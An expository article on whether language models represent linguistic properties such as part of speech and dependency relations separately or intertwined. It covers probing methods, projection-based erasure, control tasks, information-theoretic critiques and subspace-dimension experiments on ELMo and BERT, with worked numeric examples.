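# Disentangled and intertwined representations of linguistic properties in language models

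## What it means for linguistic properties to be separate or intertwined in a model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. For every word in a sentence, each layer of the network computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, from the vectors of the layer before. This vector is the word's representation at that layer. Researchers can recover a good deal of grammatical information from it, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb and whether it is the subject or object of its clause. The model learns from plain text that isn't labeled with these categories.

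Two linguistic properties are disentangled in a model if one can read or change either without reading or changing the other, and intertwined if one cannot. For example, part of speech and grammatical role might occupy separate parts of the vector, so that one could inspect or alter how the model handles nouns and verbs and leave subjects and objects alone. If they share the same numbers instead, reading or changing one also reads or changes the other. Researchers disagree about which arrangement models use. Much of the disagreement arises because "without reading or changing the other" has several meanings, and a model can satisfy one but not another.

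### One word in three sentences

In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), Houghton, Zhou and colleagues use "walk" as their example because it can be a noun or a verb in English. A word's part of speech is its grammatical class in its sentence, so "walk" is a verb in "They walk to work" and a noun in "The walk took an hour". A dependency relation is a labelled link from a word to its head, the word it depends on. In "The walk took an hour", "walk" depends on "took" with the label "subject". The main verb depends on no other word, and annotators mark it as the root.

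The two properties are distinct. In "They enjoyed the walk", "walk" is still a noun, but it is now an object. The table below compares the three uses and shows the vectors that a very small model might compute for "walk". The numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer.

| Sentence | Part of speech | Dependency relation | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They walk to work | verb | root | (0.5, 1.2, −0.3) | (0.9, 1.0, −0.1) | (1.6, 0.9, 0.0) |
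| The walk took an hour | noun | subject of "took" | (0.5, 1.2, −0.3) | (0.2, 1.1, −0.6) | (−0.7, 0.9, −0.8) |
| They enjoyed the walk | noun | object of "enjoyed" | (0.5, 1.2, −0.3) | (0.1, 1.2, 0.1) | (−0.8, 1.0, 0.7) |

At layer 0, the network looks the word up in a list, so "walk" gets the same vector in all three sentences (some models add a signal for the word's position). Every later layer mixes in information from other words in the sentence. BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses the words on both sides, while GPT-type models use only the words before. The base version of BERT has 12 layers after layer 0, and each gives every word a vector of 768 numbers. When a model splits a long word into pieces, researchers take the vector of one piece or combine the vectors of all of them.

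By layer 2, the invented model represents each property with a separate number. The first number is high for the verb and low for the nouns, the second hardly changes, as if it represented the word "walk" itself, and the third differs between the subject and the object. Real models mostly don't separate properties this neatly, at least not number by number.

The labels in the table follow Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates grammar consistently across languages. It publishes treebanks, which are collections of sentences in which every word is marked with its part of speech, its head, and its relation to that head. Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, trace the scheme to the Stanford dependencies, Google's universal part-of-speech tags, and Interset, a common format for different tag sets. The version of 15 May 2026 has 2,337,062 sentences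 and about 38 million words, according to Universal Dependencies (2026).

"Part of speech" can refer to somewhat different properties in different studies, because treebanks differ in how finely they divide their categories. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) uses 17 parts of speech and 36 relations from Universal Dependencies. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) uses 45 of each from the Penn Treebank, an older English collection. The Penn Treebank has separate tags for singular and plural nouns, so part of speech in that study includes grammatical number.

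### Probes, directions and projection

To test whether a representation carries a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors as input and predicts the treebank's labels. They freeze the language model, so its parameters don't change while the probe is trained. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the information was in the vectors, or at least the vectors made it easy to learn. A powerful enough classifier can learn almost any labelling, so researchers keep probes small and check them against arbitrary labels. To predict part of speech, the probe takes one word's vector, and to predict a dependency relation, it usually takes the vectors of the word and its head, joined end to end.

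The simplest probes are linear. To tell verbs from nouns, a linear probe multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the word as a verb if the total exceeds some threshold. The weights also form a vector, which we can scale to length one to get a direction d in the space of possible representations. The dot product h·d measures how far h extends along d. Saying that a model "has a direction for verbs" means that verbs lie further along some d than nouns do.

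One direction is often not enough to separate more than two labels. A set of directions and all their linear combinations form a subspace. A linear probe for 17 parts of speech needs at most 16 directions, which span a small part of BERT's 768-dimensional space.

Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that d₁·d₂ = 0. Moving a vector along one of them then doesn't change its component along the other. But in a space with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal. Two directions drawn at random from 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is perfect alignment. Finding nearly orthogonal directions for two properties is therefore weak evidence of separation by itself, and it needs to be compared with the cosines between unrelated directions.

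Orthogonality also gives a way of taking a property out. To project a direction d out of a vector h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

h − (h·d)d

If h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, then h·d = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6d from h leaves (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of this new vector with d is zero. Doing the same to every word's vector makes all of these dot products zero, so a probe that uses only the component along d can't distinguish between words. The same method works for a whole subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and I is the identity matrix, then (I − UUᵀ)h is h with its component in that subspace removed. Hernandez and Andreas use this operation to remove small subspaces from BERT.

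### Four senses of "separate"

With these tools, we can define more precisely what it might mean for two properties to be separate in a representation. The literature uses at least four senses of separateness.

1. Each property is predictable on its own: one probe recovers part of speech and another recovers, say, grammatical number.
2. The properties have orthogonal directions, or orthogonal subspaces if one direction does not suffice.
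3. The properties sit in different neurons, a neuron being a single number in the vector.
4. One can change either property without changing the other: after an edit to the representation, the model treats a noun as a verb and still treats a singular as a singular.

These can differ even in a model with two neurons. Part of speech and number make a convenient pair, because "walk" can appear in all four combinations: "the walk", "the walks", "she walks", "they walk". Part of speech and dependency relation would be less convenient, since a word's class limits the relations it can have. Let p be 1 for a verb and −1 for a noun, and let n be 1 for a plural and −1 for a singular. Here are two ways to encode p and n in a pair of numbers.

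| Use | Orthogonal code: p(1, 1) + n(1, −1) | Oblique code: p(1, 0) + n(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| they walk (verb, plural) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| she walks (verb, singular) | (0, 2) | (0, −1) |
| the walks (noun, plural) | (0, −2) | (0, 1) |
| the walk (noun, singular) | (−2, 0) | (−2, −1) |

In the orthogonal code, add the two numbers and the sign gives the part of speech; subtract the second from the first and the sign gives the grammatical number. Both properties are perfectly predictable and their directions stand at right angles. Neither neuron belongs to either property, however. The first neuron is 0 both for "she walks" and for "the walks", which have neither part of speech nor number in common. Someone who went through the model neuron by neuron would call it a muddle, and someone who looked along the diagonals would find it tidy. (The reverse inference is safe: if two properties use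 different neurons, their directions are orthogonal automatically.)

The oblique code also lets probes read both properties perfectly. The second neuron gives the number, and the first minus the second gives the part of speech. But the two probes' directions are no longer at right angles, so erasing one property can damage the other. Suppose an experimenter erases grammatical number by projecting out the number probe's direction, (0, 1). The second neuron becomes 0 everywhere. "She walks" and "the walks" both become (0, 0), and no probe of any kind can now tell that verb from that noun.

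The damage depends on which direction is removed. In the oblique code, a change of number moves the vector along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction instead turns every vector into p(0.5, −0.5), which removes number completely and leaves part of speech intact. In an oblique code, then, the direction a probe uses to detect a property differs from the direction in which that property moves the vector.

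Changing one property by itself also doesn't require the properties' directions to be at right angles. Adding (2, 0) to the oblique vector for "the walk" gives (0, −1), the vector for "she walks", so the noun becomes a verb but stays singular.

A representation can also store properties separately without allowing separate control of them. Suppose part of speech and number each have their own neuron, so that the vector is (p, n), and later layers compute how plural the word is as n + 0.5p, treating it as plural when the score is positive. For "the walk", both neurons are −1 and the score is −1.5, so the word is singular. An experimenter who wants the model to treat the word as a verb might set the first neuron to 3, since such edits often go beyond a feature's usual range. The score then rises to 0.5, and the model treats the word as plural even though the number neuron has not changed. The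 ordinary verb value of 1 would have raised the score only to −0.5. The two neurons do not interact here, because changing both at once shifts the score by the sum of their separate effects, but changing the first still affects both part of speech and number.

### Where the word "disentangled" comes from

Machine learning researchers wrote about "disentangling", mostly for images, well before anyone applied the term to grammar in language models. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Higgins, Amos and colleagues trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wanted each feature of a learned code to match one relevant factor behind the data, and the term to Yoshua Bengio's 2009 work. Bengio, Courville and Vincent made the goal widely known in *Representation Learning* (2012). They distinguish it from invariance, which means discarding whatever a given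 task does not need, whereas a disentangled representation should keep as much information as is practical and separate it by factor.

What counts as sorted has remained contentious. Most people agree that one dimension should not mix several factors. They disagree on whether each factor should have exactly one dimension, and on whether a linear classifier should be able to recover it. Higgins and colleagues proposed to settle this by looking at changes. Their example is a small grid world with one object that can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour. A representation is disentangled if it divides into subspaces such that each kind of change affects one subspace and leaves the rest fixed. For two kinds of change g₁ and g₂ and a vector with parts v₁ and v₂, that is

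(g₁, g₂)·(v₁, v₂) = (g₁·v₁, g₂·v₂)

Under this definition, a subspace can have any number of dimensions, and it need not line up with neurons or be orthogonal to the other subspaces. The oblique code above qualifies, because switching noun to verb moves the vector only along (1, 0) and switching number moves it only along (1, 1). Even when a representation is disentangled in this formal sense, carelessly erasing one property can ruin another.

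Whether a representation is disentangled under this definition also depends on how one divides the changes into factors. A representation with one subspace for position and one for colour is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position count as two and the subspace mixes them. Some divisions make disentanglement impossible. For example, no representation can give each axis of rotation an independent subspace, because the result of turning an object about two axes depends on the order of the turns. Grammar has the same problem in a less clear-cut form, since annotators decide whether number is part of "part of speech" or a separate factor. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) still finds no widely agreed definition of disentanglement.

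*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a network cannot learn a disentangled representation from data alone, without assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, two independent factors with the same bell-shaped spread form a round cloud when plotted against each other. If the cloud is rotated by 45 degrees, it looks the same, but each new axis is a mixture of both factors. The cloud alone therefore cannot determine which axes are the original ones. The theorem shows that the same problem arises for any set of independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, and all of them fit the observations equally well.

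Locatello and colleagues point out that their result does not show that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, because real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. But when they trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

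Language models are usually trained to predict words, which does not require them to represent grammatical properties separately, so there is no general reason to expect each property to have its own axis. However, researchers have labels for these properties from treebanks, so they can study how a trained network arranges properties that linguists have already named, without having to discover them from the network itself.

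### What the researchers claim

The main positions on whether linguistic properties are separate or intertwined in a model conflict less directly than they appear to, because researchers do not all mean the same thing by "separate".

Hernandez and Andreas hold that linguistic features, including dependency relations, occupy low-dimensional linear subspaces of the representation, and that these subspaces mostly do not line up with individual neurons. This claim is about each property on its own, so the subspaces of two properties could still overlap.

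Starace and colleagues report that models encode related categories jointly, both within one level of grammar, as with verbs and auxiliaries, and across levels, as with adverbs and the adverbial-modifier relation. They call categories jointly encoded when removing the information for one damages the model's representation of another, as happened with the oblique code.

Houghton and colleagues treat linguistic properties as partly separate and partly intertwined. In their view, a word's representation combines abstract information, such as what all verbs share, with information specific to one word in one class, such as "walk" as a verb. They add that the abstract parts are nearly orthogonal to each other and that the specific part overlaps with both.

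The last position concerns control. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) hold that features can each respond to a single concept and can act without interacting, yet changing one feature may still change several concepts in the model's subsequent behavior.

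## Why intertwined properties make a model hard to analyse

Researchers usually test whether two properties are separate by training a probe for each, or by erasing one and checking whether the other survives. Both tests can mislead when the properties are correlated in ordinary text. A probe for part of speech may succeed by using the dependency relation, if the relation predicts the part of speech. Erasing the relation may also damage part of speech, even in a model that stores the two in orthogonal directions, because the experimenter has to use text in which the two are correlated to find the direction to remove.

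### Correlation that starts in the language

Some of the overlap comes from the annotation scheme. In "the hostile crowd", annotators link "hostile" to "crowd" with the relation amod, short for adjectival modifier. The dependent, here "hostile", is nearly always an adjective. The table shows how closely five relations determine the dependent's part of speech in the English Web Treebank, which has roughly 250,000 words. The counts come from Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*.

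| Relation | Example (dependent in bold) | Links | Most common part of speech of the dependent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aux (auxiliary) | **will** survive | 8,066 | auxiliary | 100% |
| det (determiner) | **the** article | 19,441 | determiner | 99.9% |
| amod (adjectival modifier) | **hostile** crowd | 12,236 | adjective | 93% |
| advmod (adverbial modifier) | **too** complicated | 13,980 | adverb | 83% |
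| nsubj (subject) | **we** moved | 19,889 | pronoun | 64% |

In the Universal Dependencies counts, the aux label has no exceptions and det has only 14, all pronouns. The exceptions to amod are mostly verbs, such as "provoking" in "thought-provoking film". Advmod is more closely tied to part of speech than it looks, because most of its dependents that aren't adverbs are particles such as "n't". Adverbs and particles together make up 99% of its dependents. The choice of text and the annotators' habits may also affect the figures. In ParTUT, a smaller English treebank from Universal Dependencies, adjectives account for 99% of amod dependents rather than 93%. Subjects vary much more in part of speech, with nouns (24%) and proper nouns (10%) as well as pronouns.

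The dependence is weaker in the other direction, from part of speech to syntactic relation. According to Universal Dependencies, the 43,075 nouns in the English Web Treebank enter into 35 different relations, and the most common, object, accounts for only 20% of the nouns. The treebank also has 15,925 auxiliaries, and only about half of them carry the aux relation. Annotators label others, such as "is" in "my life is too complicated", as copulas. Even so, the correlation between being an auxiliary and having the aux label is about 0.7.

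These regularities are properties of language itself. If a model represents dependency relations well, a probe can therefore use that information to help predict part of speech, whether or not the model represents part of speech separately.

### A worked example with two properties

A small example separates correlation in the language from overlap in the representation. Suppose that two properties z₁ and z₂ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and that the model represents a word as

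h = z₁u + z₂v

where u and v are vectors of length one. The properties may correlate in the text, and the directions u and v may overlap in the model. Neither implies the other.

A probe can predict z₁ better than chance even when the model has no separate representation of it. If the model represents only z₂, so that h = z₂v, and z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.6, the two properties agree for 80% of words. A probe for z₁ can then be right 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A milder version of the problem arises when the model represents both properties. If u and v are orthogonal and there is no noise, a probe for z₁ can use u alone. With random noise of variance 1 in each direction, the best least-squares probe puts 0.37 times as much weight on v as on u, because z₂ provides information about z₁ that the noise obscures.

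A simple way to erase z₁ is to average the vectors of all words with z₁ = +1, do the same for z₁ = −1, and project out the direction in which the two averages differ. To see how this affects z₂, we can measure the distance between the averages for z₂ = +1 and z₂ = −1, which we call the z₂ gap.

In case A, u and v are orthogonal, but the properties correlate at 0.6. Among words with z₁ = +1, z₂ averages 0.6, so h averages u + 0.6v. Among words with z₁ = −1, h averages −u − 0.6v. The difference between these averages therefore points along u + 0.6v, not u. Similarly, the averages for z₂ differ by 2(0.6u + v), which has length 2√1.36, or 2.33. Projecting out u + 0.6v leaves only the perpendicular direction, −0.6u + v, along which the z₂ averages differ by 2(1 − 0.36)/√1.36, or 1.10.

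In case B, the properties don't correlate, but their directions overlap, with u·v = 0.6. The averages for z₁ now differ along u, and the z₂ gap is 2.0. In coordinates where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), projecting out u sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns v into (0, 0.8) and cuts the z₂ gap to 1.6.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between z₁ and z₂ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Overlap of directions, u·v | 0 | 0.6 |
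| Direction that erasure removes | u + 0.6v | u |
| z₂ gap before and after | 2.33 → 1.10 | 2.00 → 1.60 |
| The same on text where z₁ and z₂ don't correlate | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 1.60 |

Erasing z₁ harms z₂ in both cases, but more in case A, where the model represents the two in perpendicular directions. An experimenter who saw only the damage might conclude that the representation in case A is more intertwined.

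The harm here is a weaker signal for z₂. Without noise, a probe can still read z₂ perfectly after either erasure, but with noise, it makes more mistakes when the gap is smaller.

The erasures also differ in how thoroughly they remove z₁. In case B, the remaining vector is (0, 0.8z₂), and no probe can recover any information about z₁ from it. In case A, the averages for the two values of z₁ coincide, so a linear probe trained by least squares or logistic regression learns nothing about z₁. A nonlinear probe could still recover z₁ exactly, because the remaining coordinate is ±0.34 when the properties agree and ±1.37 when they disagree, and its sign gives z₂. A threshold set by hand at zero would also get z₁ right 80% of the time, because z₂ agrees with z₁ that often.

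The last row of the table suggests that one could tell the cases apart by estimating the direction from text in which the properties don't correlate. One could discard or reweight words until z₁ and z₂ agree exactly half the time. In case A the averages would then differ along u, and erasure would not affect z₂. Grammatical properties often can't be balanced this way. In the English Web Treebank, balancing det against part of speech would make the result depend on 14 pronouns, and aux has no words to balance it with. Holding part of speech fixed is easier, for example by comparing nouns that are subjects with nouns that are objects. Some researchers instead write nonsense sentences, which break the usual links between words and structure.

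In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) raise the same worry about erasing properties from BERT, and check for it by giving the erased labels back to the model. Steering has the same problem, even though it adds a direction instead of removing one. In case A, adding a multiple of u + 0.6v to change z₁ also shifts z₂.

### Control tasks

Several attempts to fix probing have focused on a different shortcut, the identity of the word. In the English Web Treebank, "time" is a noun 467 times out of 468, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector can rely largely on a memorised list of tags. Of the ten most frequent forms that occur both as nouns and as another part of speech, only "work" is split about evenly, with 140 uses as a noun and 135 as a verb.

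Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "walk" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears. No grammatical pattern predicts these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Control-task selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

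They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. On the lower of these layers, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags but also 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

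A control task for finding a word's head gives each word an arbitrary rule, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real heads and 93.0% on these arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy on real heads is weak evidence that ELMo represents syntax.

The control also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's lower layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its upper layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the lower layer, which would help a probe there predict both the real and the random tags.

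However, a selective probe can still read the wrong grammatical property. In the earlier example, the model represents only z₂, yet the probe for z₁ gets 80%. If z₂ is unrelated to which word is present, the probe can't learn random labels for words, so it scores about 50% on the control task. Its selectivity is 30 points, all of which come from z₂. A control task can show that a part-of-speech probe can memorise words, but not whether it relies on dependency relations.

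*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) questions the control itself. It points out that random labels remove all ambiguity, because a word like "love" must have the same tag everywhere. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table, with a guess for unseen words. The paper also questions whether a good probe should be bad at memorising, since learning a language involves memorising its words.

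*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. Its method uses a prompt to get the label from the language model, without a separate classifier. Accuracy on random part-of-speech tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below accuracy on the real ones. By that measure the method would be the least selective of those compared, but a different test in the paper indicated the opposite. The high accuracy on random tags is less surprising given that a random tag depends only on the word, and a representation usually contains plenty of information about which word it represents.

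Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, share the concern about powerful probes but measure bits instead of accuracy. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the representations, and count the bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels. A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags needs many bits even if it is accurate. Correlated properties are still a problem, because if the representations encode a dependency relation that predicts the part of speech, that also shortens the message.

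### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues also question what probing can reveal in principle. They treat it as an estimate of the mutual information between a linguistic label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before we see the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after. A probe's average log loss can't fall below H(T | R), so a better probe gives a closer estimate of it. If we want to estimate mutual information, we should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. It then makes no sense to ask whether the representation has the information or the probe has merely learned the task.

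Their main argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a signal can add information about something else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors contain no more information about parts of speech or dependency relations than the sentence does. If BERT also never gives exactly the same vector to two different words in context, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the two must contain the same amount of this information.

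The assumption that vectors never coincide is mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision of real computers. Under this assumption, a single word's vector identifies the whole sentence, so every word's vector contains, in this sense, every property that can be worked out from the sentence.

Mutual information cannot show whether properties are intertwined. The orthogonal and oblique codes for "walk" in the previous section contain the same information, because either can be converted into the other. The mutual information between z₁ and z₂ is 0.28 bits in case A and zero in case B, whatever u and v are, because it depends on the correlation in the text and not on the overlap in the model.

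Pimentel and colleagues still compare representations, though they think the comparison measures something about language rather than about BERT. They trained probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages, and on fastText, which gives each word form the same vector in every context. The difference between the two results estimates how much the rest of the sentence helps. For English part of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. For English dependency labels, where the probe was given both the word and its head, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits, of which 1.00 remained with fastText and 0.45 with BERT.

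On part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages. In theory it can't do worse, so the negative results must come from the difficulty of training probes on limited data. Even so, the comparison shows how much of both properties one can guess from the words alone. Word identity therefore adds to the correlation that the annotation scheme creates between part of speech and dependency relation.

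### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem and conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use little of it. Similarly, BERT can make part of speech easier to read without adding any information. They therefore measure only the information that a chosen family of probes can use, and their experiments use linear probes.

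Their method also corrects a flaw in the usual comparison with a baseline. Researchers often take a probe's accuracy on the model's representation and subtract its accuracy on plain word vectors. But a representation that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "work" would score below the word vectors, because most words aren't ambiguous, even though it contains the information they lack.

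Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline B joined end to end with the representation R, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros. The score is the difference in performance:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Both probes have the baseline, so the comparison measures only what the representation adds, and the representation does not score lower for lacking information the baseline already provides.

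With plain word vectors as the baseline, conditional probing and ordinary subtraction gave different results for where part of speech is available. On ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper one, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the difference between the layers. For dependency labels, the values rose from 0.99 and 0.81 with subtraction to 1.00 and 0.87 with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT with 12 layers, subtraction made part of speech appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word itself was fading, and that the information that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network.

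Hewitt and colleagues condition only on word vectors, but one could use a second linguistic property as the baseline. To test whether a part-of-speech probe relies only on the dependency relation, one would give the correct relation to two probes, give the representation to just one of them, and compare their scores. In the model that represents only z₂, conditioning on z₂ correctly reduces the score for z₁ to zero. The score is 0.72 bits in case A, which is all the uncertainty about z₁ that remains once z₂ is known, and 1 bit in case B.

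The test needs cases where the baseline leaves some uncertainty about the property being probed. The aux relation fully determines a word's part of speech, so the score for those words would be zero in any model. Conditioning on part of speech and probing for the relation is more promising, since nouns alone can have any of 35 relations.

A probe can get a perfect conditional score even when two properties are encoded along the same direction. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and that u and v are the same direction, so that h = (z₁ + z₂)u. Whenever the properties differ, h is zero, and a probe given only h can't determine which of them is positive. A probe that is also given z₂ can subtract it and recover z₁ every time, which gives a score of one bit. But projecting out u to erase z₁ would reduce every vector to zero, which would erase z₂ as well.

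## Small subspaces for part of speech and dependency relations in ELMo and BERT

In 2021, Hernandez and Andreas made a strong early case that grammatical properties have compact encodings. They looked for the smallest number of dimensions from which a probe can predict a property almost as well as from the whole representation. In BERT, ten dimensions or fewer out of 768 were enough for part of speech, and six or fewer were enough for dependency labels. By removing subspaces of three and four dimensions from BERT, they could also damage its choice of noun forms without affecting its choice of verb forms, and vice versa. However, small subspaces can overlap, and Hernandez and Andreas did not measure whether those for part of speech and dependency relations do.

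### The search for the smallest subspace

The method puts a bottleneck in front of the probe. A matrix Π turns each vector into d numbers, and a two-layer neural network predicts the label from those numbers alone. Hernandez and Andreas train the matrix and the network together, so Π learns to keep whatever directions help the prediction. They try every d from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on, and report the smallest d for which

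(best accuracy from the full vectors) − (accuracy from d dimensions) ≤ 0.05

They deliberately used a fairly powerful probe. Hewitt and Liang worried that such a probe might learn the task by itself, but this method limits what the probe receives. A property counts as present in a subspace even if its arrangement there is complicated.

The three tasks, all from the Penn Treebank, were to predict a word's part of speech, the label of the dependency between a word and its head, and the dependency edge, meaning which word is the head. Each had a control task with arbitrary labels. The table gives accuracy and the number of dimensions.

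| Task | ELMo layer 1 | BERT layer 0 | BERT layer 4 | BERT layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.93 in 5 | 0.81 in 4 | 0.88 in 6 | 0.85 in 10 |
| Dependency label | 0.93 in 3 | 0.83 in 6 | 0.90 in 5 | 0.88 in 6 |
| Dependency edge | 0.84 in 13 | 0.60 in 13 | 0.77 in 13 | 0.76 in 20 |
| Control for part of speech | 0.88 in 256 | 0.77 in 26 | 0.80 in 128 | 0.68 in 256 |
| Control for dependency label | 0.40 in 512 | 0.47 in 256 | 0.38 in 256 | 0.20 in 24 |
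| Control for dependency edge | 0.82 in 17 | 0.80 in 7 | 0.79 in 10 | 0.65 in 11 |

Forty-five tags can fit in six dimensions because a tag doesn't need its own dimension. If points lie on a circle, for instance, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, however many there are.

At BERT's layer 4, the first two control tasks needed 128 and 256 dimensions, so the small numbers for the real tasks don't arise merely because BERT's vectors lie along a few directions. But the control for part of speech requires telling thousands of individual words apart, so it's not surprising that it needs more dimensions than telling apart 45 grammatical classes. The control for dependency edges needed 10 dimensions, fewer than the 13 for real edges, so this comparison gives no evidence that low dimension is particular to grammar. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control is too easy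 because it has only three possible labels.

Probes on a BERT with random weights were considerably less accurate than probes on the trained model, and they needed 14 dimensions rather than 5 for part of speech at layer 1.

When accuracy is high, the tolerance of 0.05 allows a large relative increase in errors. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe for part of speech scored 0.97 with the full vector and 0.94 with five dimensions, which doubles the errors. The loss was smaller at BERT's layer 4, from 0.90 to 0.88. The linear probe did about as well there as the two-layer network with the same number of dimensions, so the tags seem to be arranged close to linearly inside the subspace.

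### Whether the two subspaces overlap

Two small subspaces can still share directions, and projecting out one then removes part of the other. BERT has enough dimensions for subspaces of six and five dimensions that don't overlap, but the search doesn't stop Π from using directions that also encode another property.

The results for layer 0 give a reason to suspect overlap. A word's vector there is the same in every sentence, yet a probe could predict dependency labels from the vectors of the word and its head with an accuracy of 0.83. Accuracy was only 0.07 higher at layer 4, where the vectors depend on context. The probe may have achieved some of this accuracy by memorising pairs of words, but it reached only 0.47 in a control where pairs had arbitrary labels. Part of speech could plausibly explain the rest, because an adjective that depends on a noun, for example, is nearly always an adjectival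 modifier. The five directions for dependency labels may therefore largely encode the parts of speech of the two words.

One could measure the overlap between the two subspaces with principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The average squared cosine of these angles is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces, its expected value is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by the dimension of the whole space. For subspaces of six and five dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, that is about 0.008, so an overlap of 0.1 would be far above chance.

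*What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) makes this kind of measurement on static word vectors, which don't change with context. For each part of speech, it takes the 100 directions in which the vectors of those words vary most. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the 300-dimensional space would have an overlap of 0.33. In one setting, the subspaces for different parts of speech had overlaps between 0.22 and 0.47, while those for the same part of speech, computed from split halves of the data, had overlaps of only 0.54 to 0.62. A comparison of BERT's subspaces would need both baselines, because sampling noise can make two estimates of the same subspace differ. These results don't settle the question about BERT, since the directions in which nouns vary need not be the directions that distinguish nouns from verbs.

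Even measured angles could mislead, and the oblique code for "walk" was a mild case of this problem. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction a probe uses to read a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction in which the model represents it. Two different features can also have probe directions that nearly coincide. Neither can happen if the representation and probe vectors all have lengths close to one, but a trained network need not satisfy that condition.

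### Removing noun and verb distinctions

The Penn Treebank's tags form groups, with four tags for nouns (singular or plural, common or proper) and several for forms of verbs. Hernandez and Andreas tested whether the subspaces have a matching structure. They found a subspace for part of speech, then looked inside it for a smaller one from which a probe could tell the noun tags apart while giving all words that aren't nouns a single label. Inside the noun subspace, they looked for a still smaller one for proper nouns. They did the same for verbs and present-tense verbs, and required 95% accuracy each time.

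In many layers, the subspaces for nouns and verbs were nested in the one for part of speech and had about half as many dimensions. BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4 had no such small subspace for nouns. Some nesting follows from the labels, because a subspace that separates all 45 tags must also separate the noun tags. But the labels don't guarantee that about half of its dimensions are enough for nouns or verbs.

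To test whether BERT uses these subspaces, they removed either a four-dimensional noun subspace or a three-dimensional verb subspace from its final layer. The test sentences had a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Each of the three test suites used a different kind of intervening phrase and had 13 sentences in four variants, with a singular or plural subject and a singular or plural verb. For each sentence, they hid the subject or the main verb, removed one of the subspaces from the final-layer vector at that position, and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the right and wrong forms.

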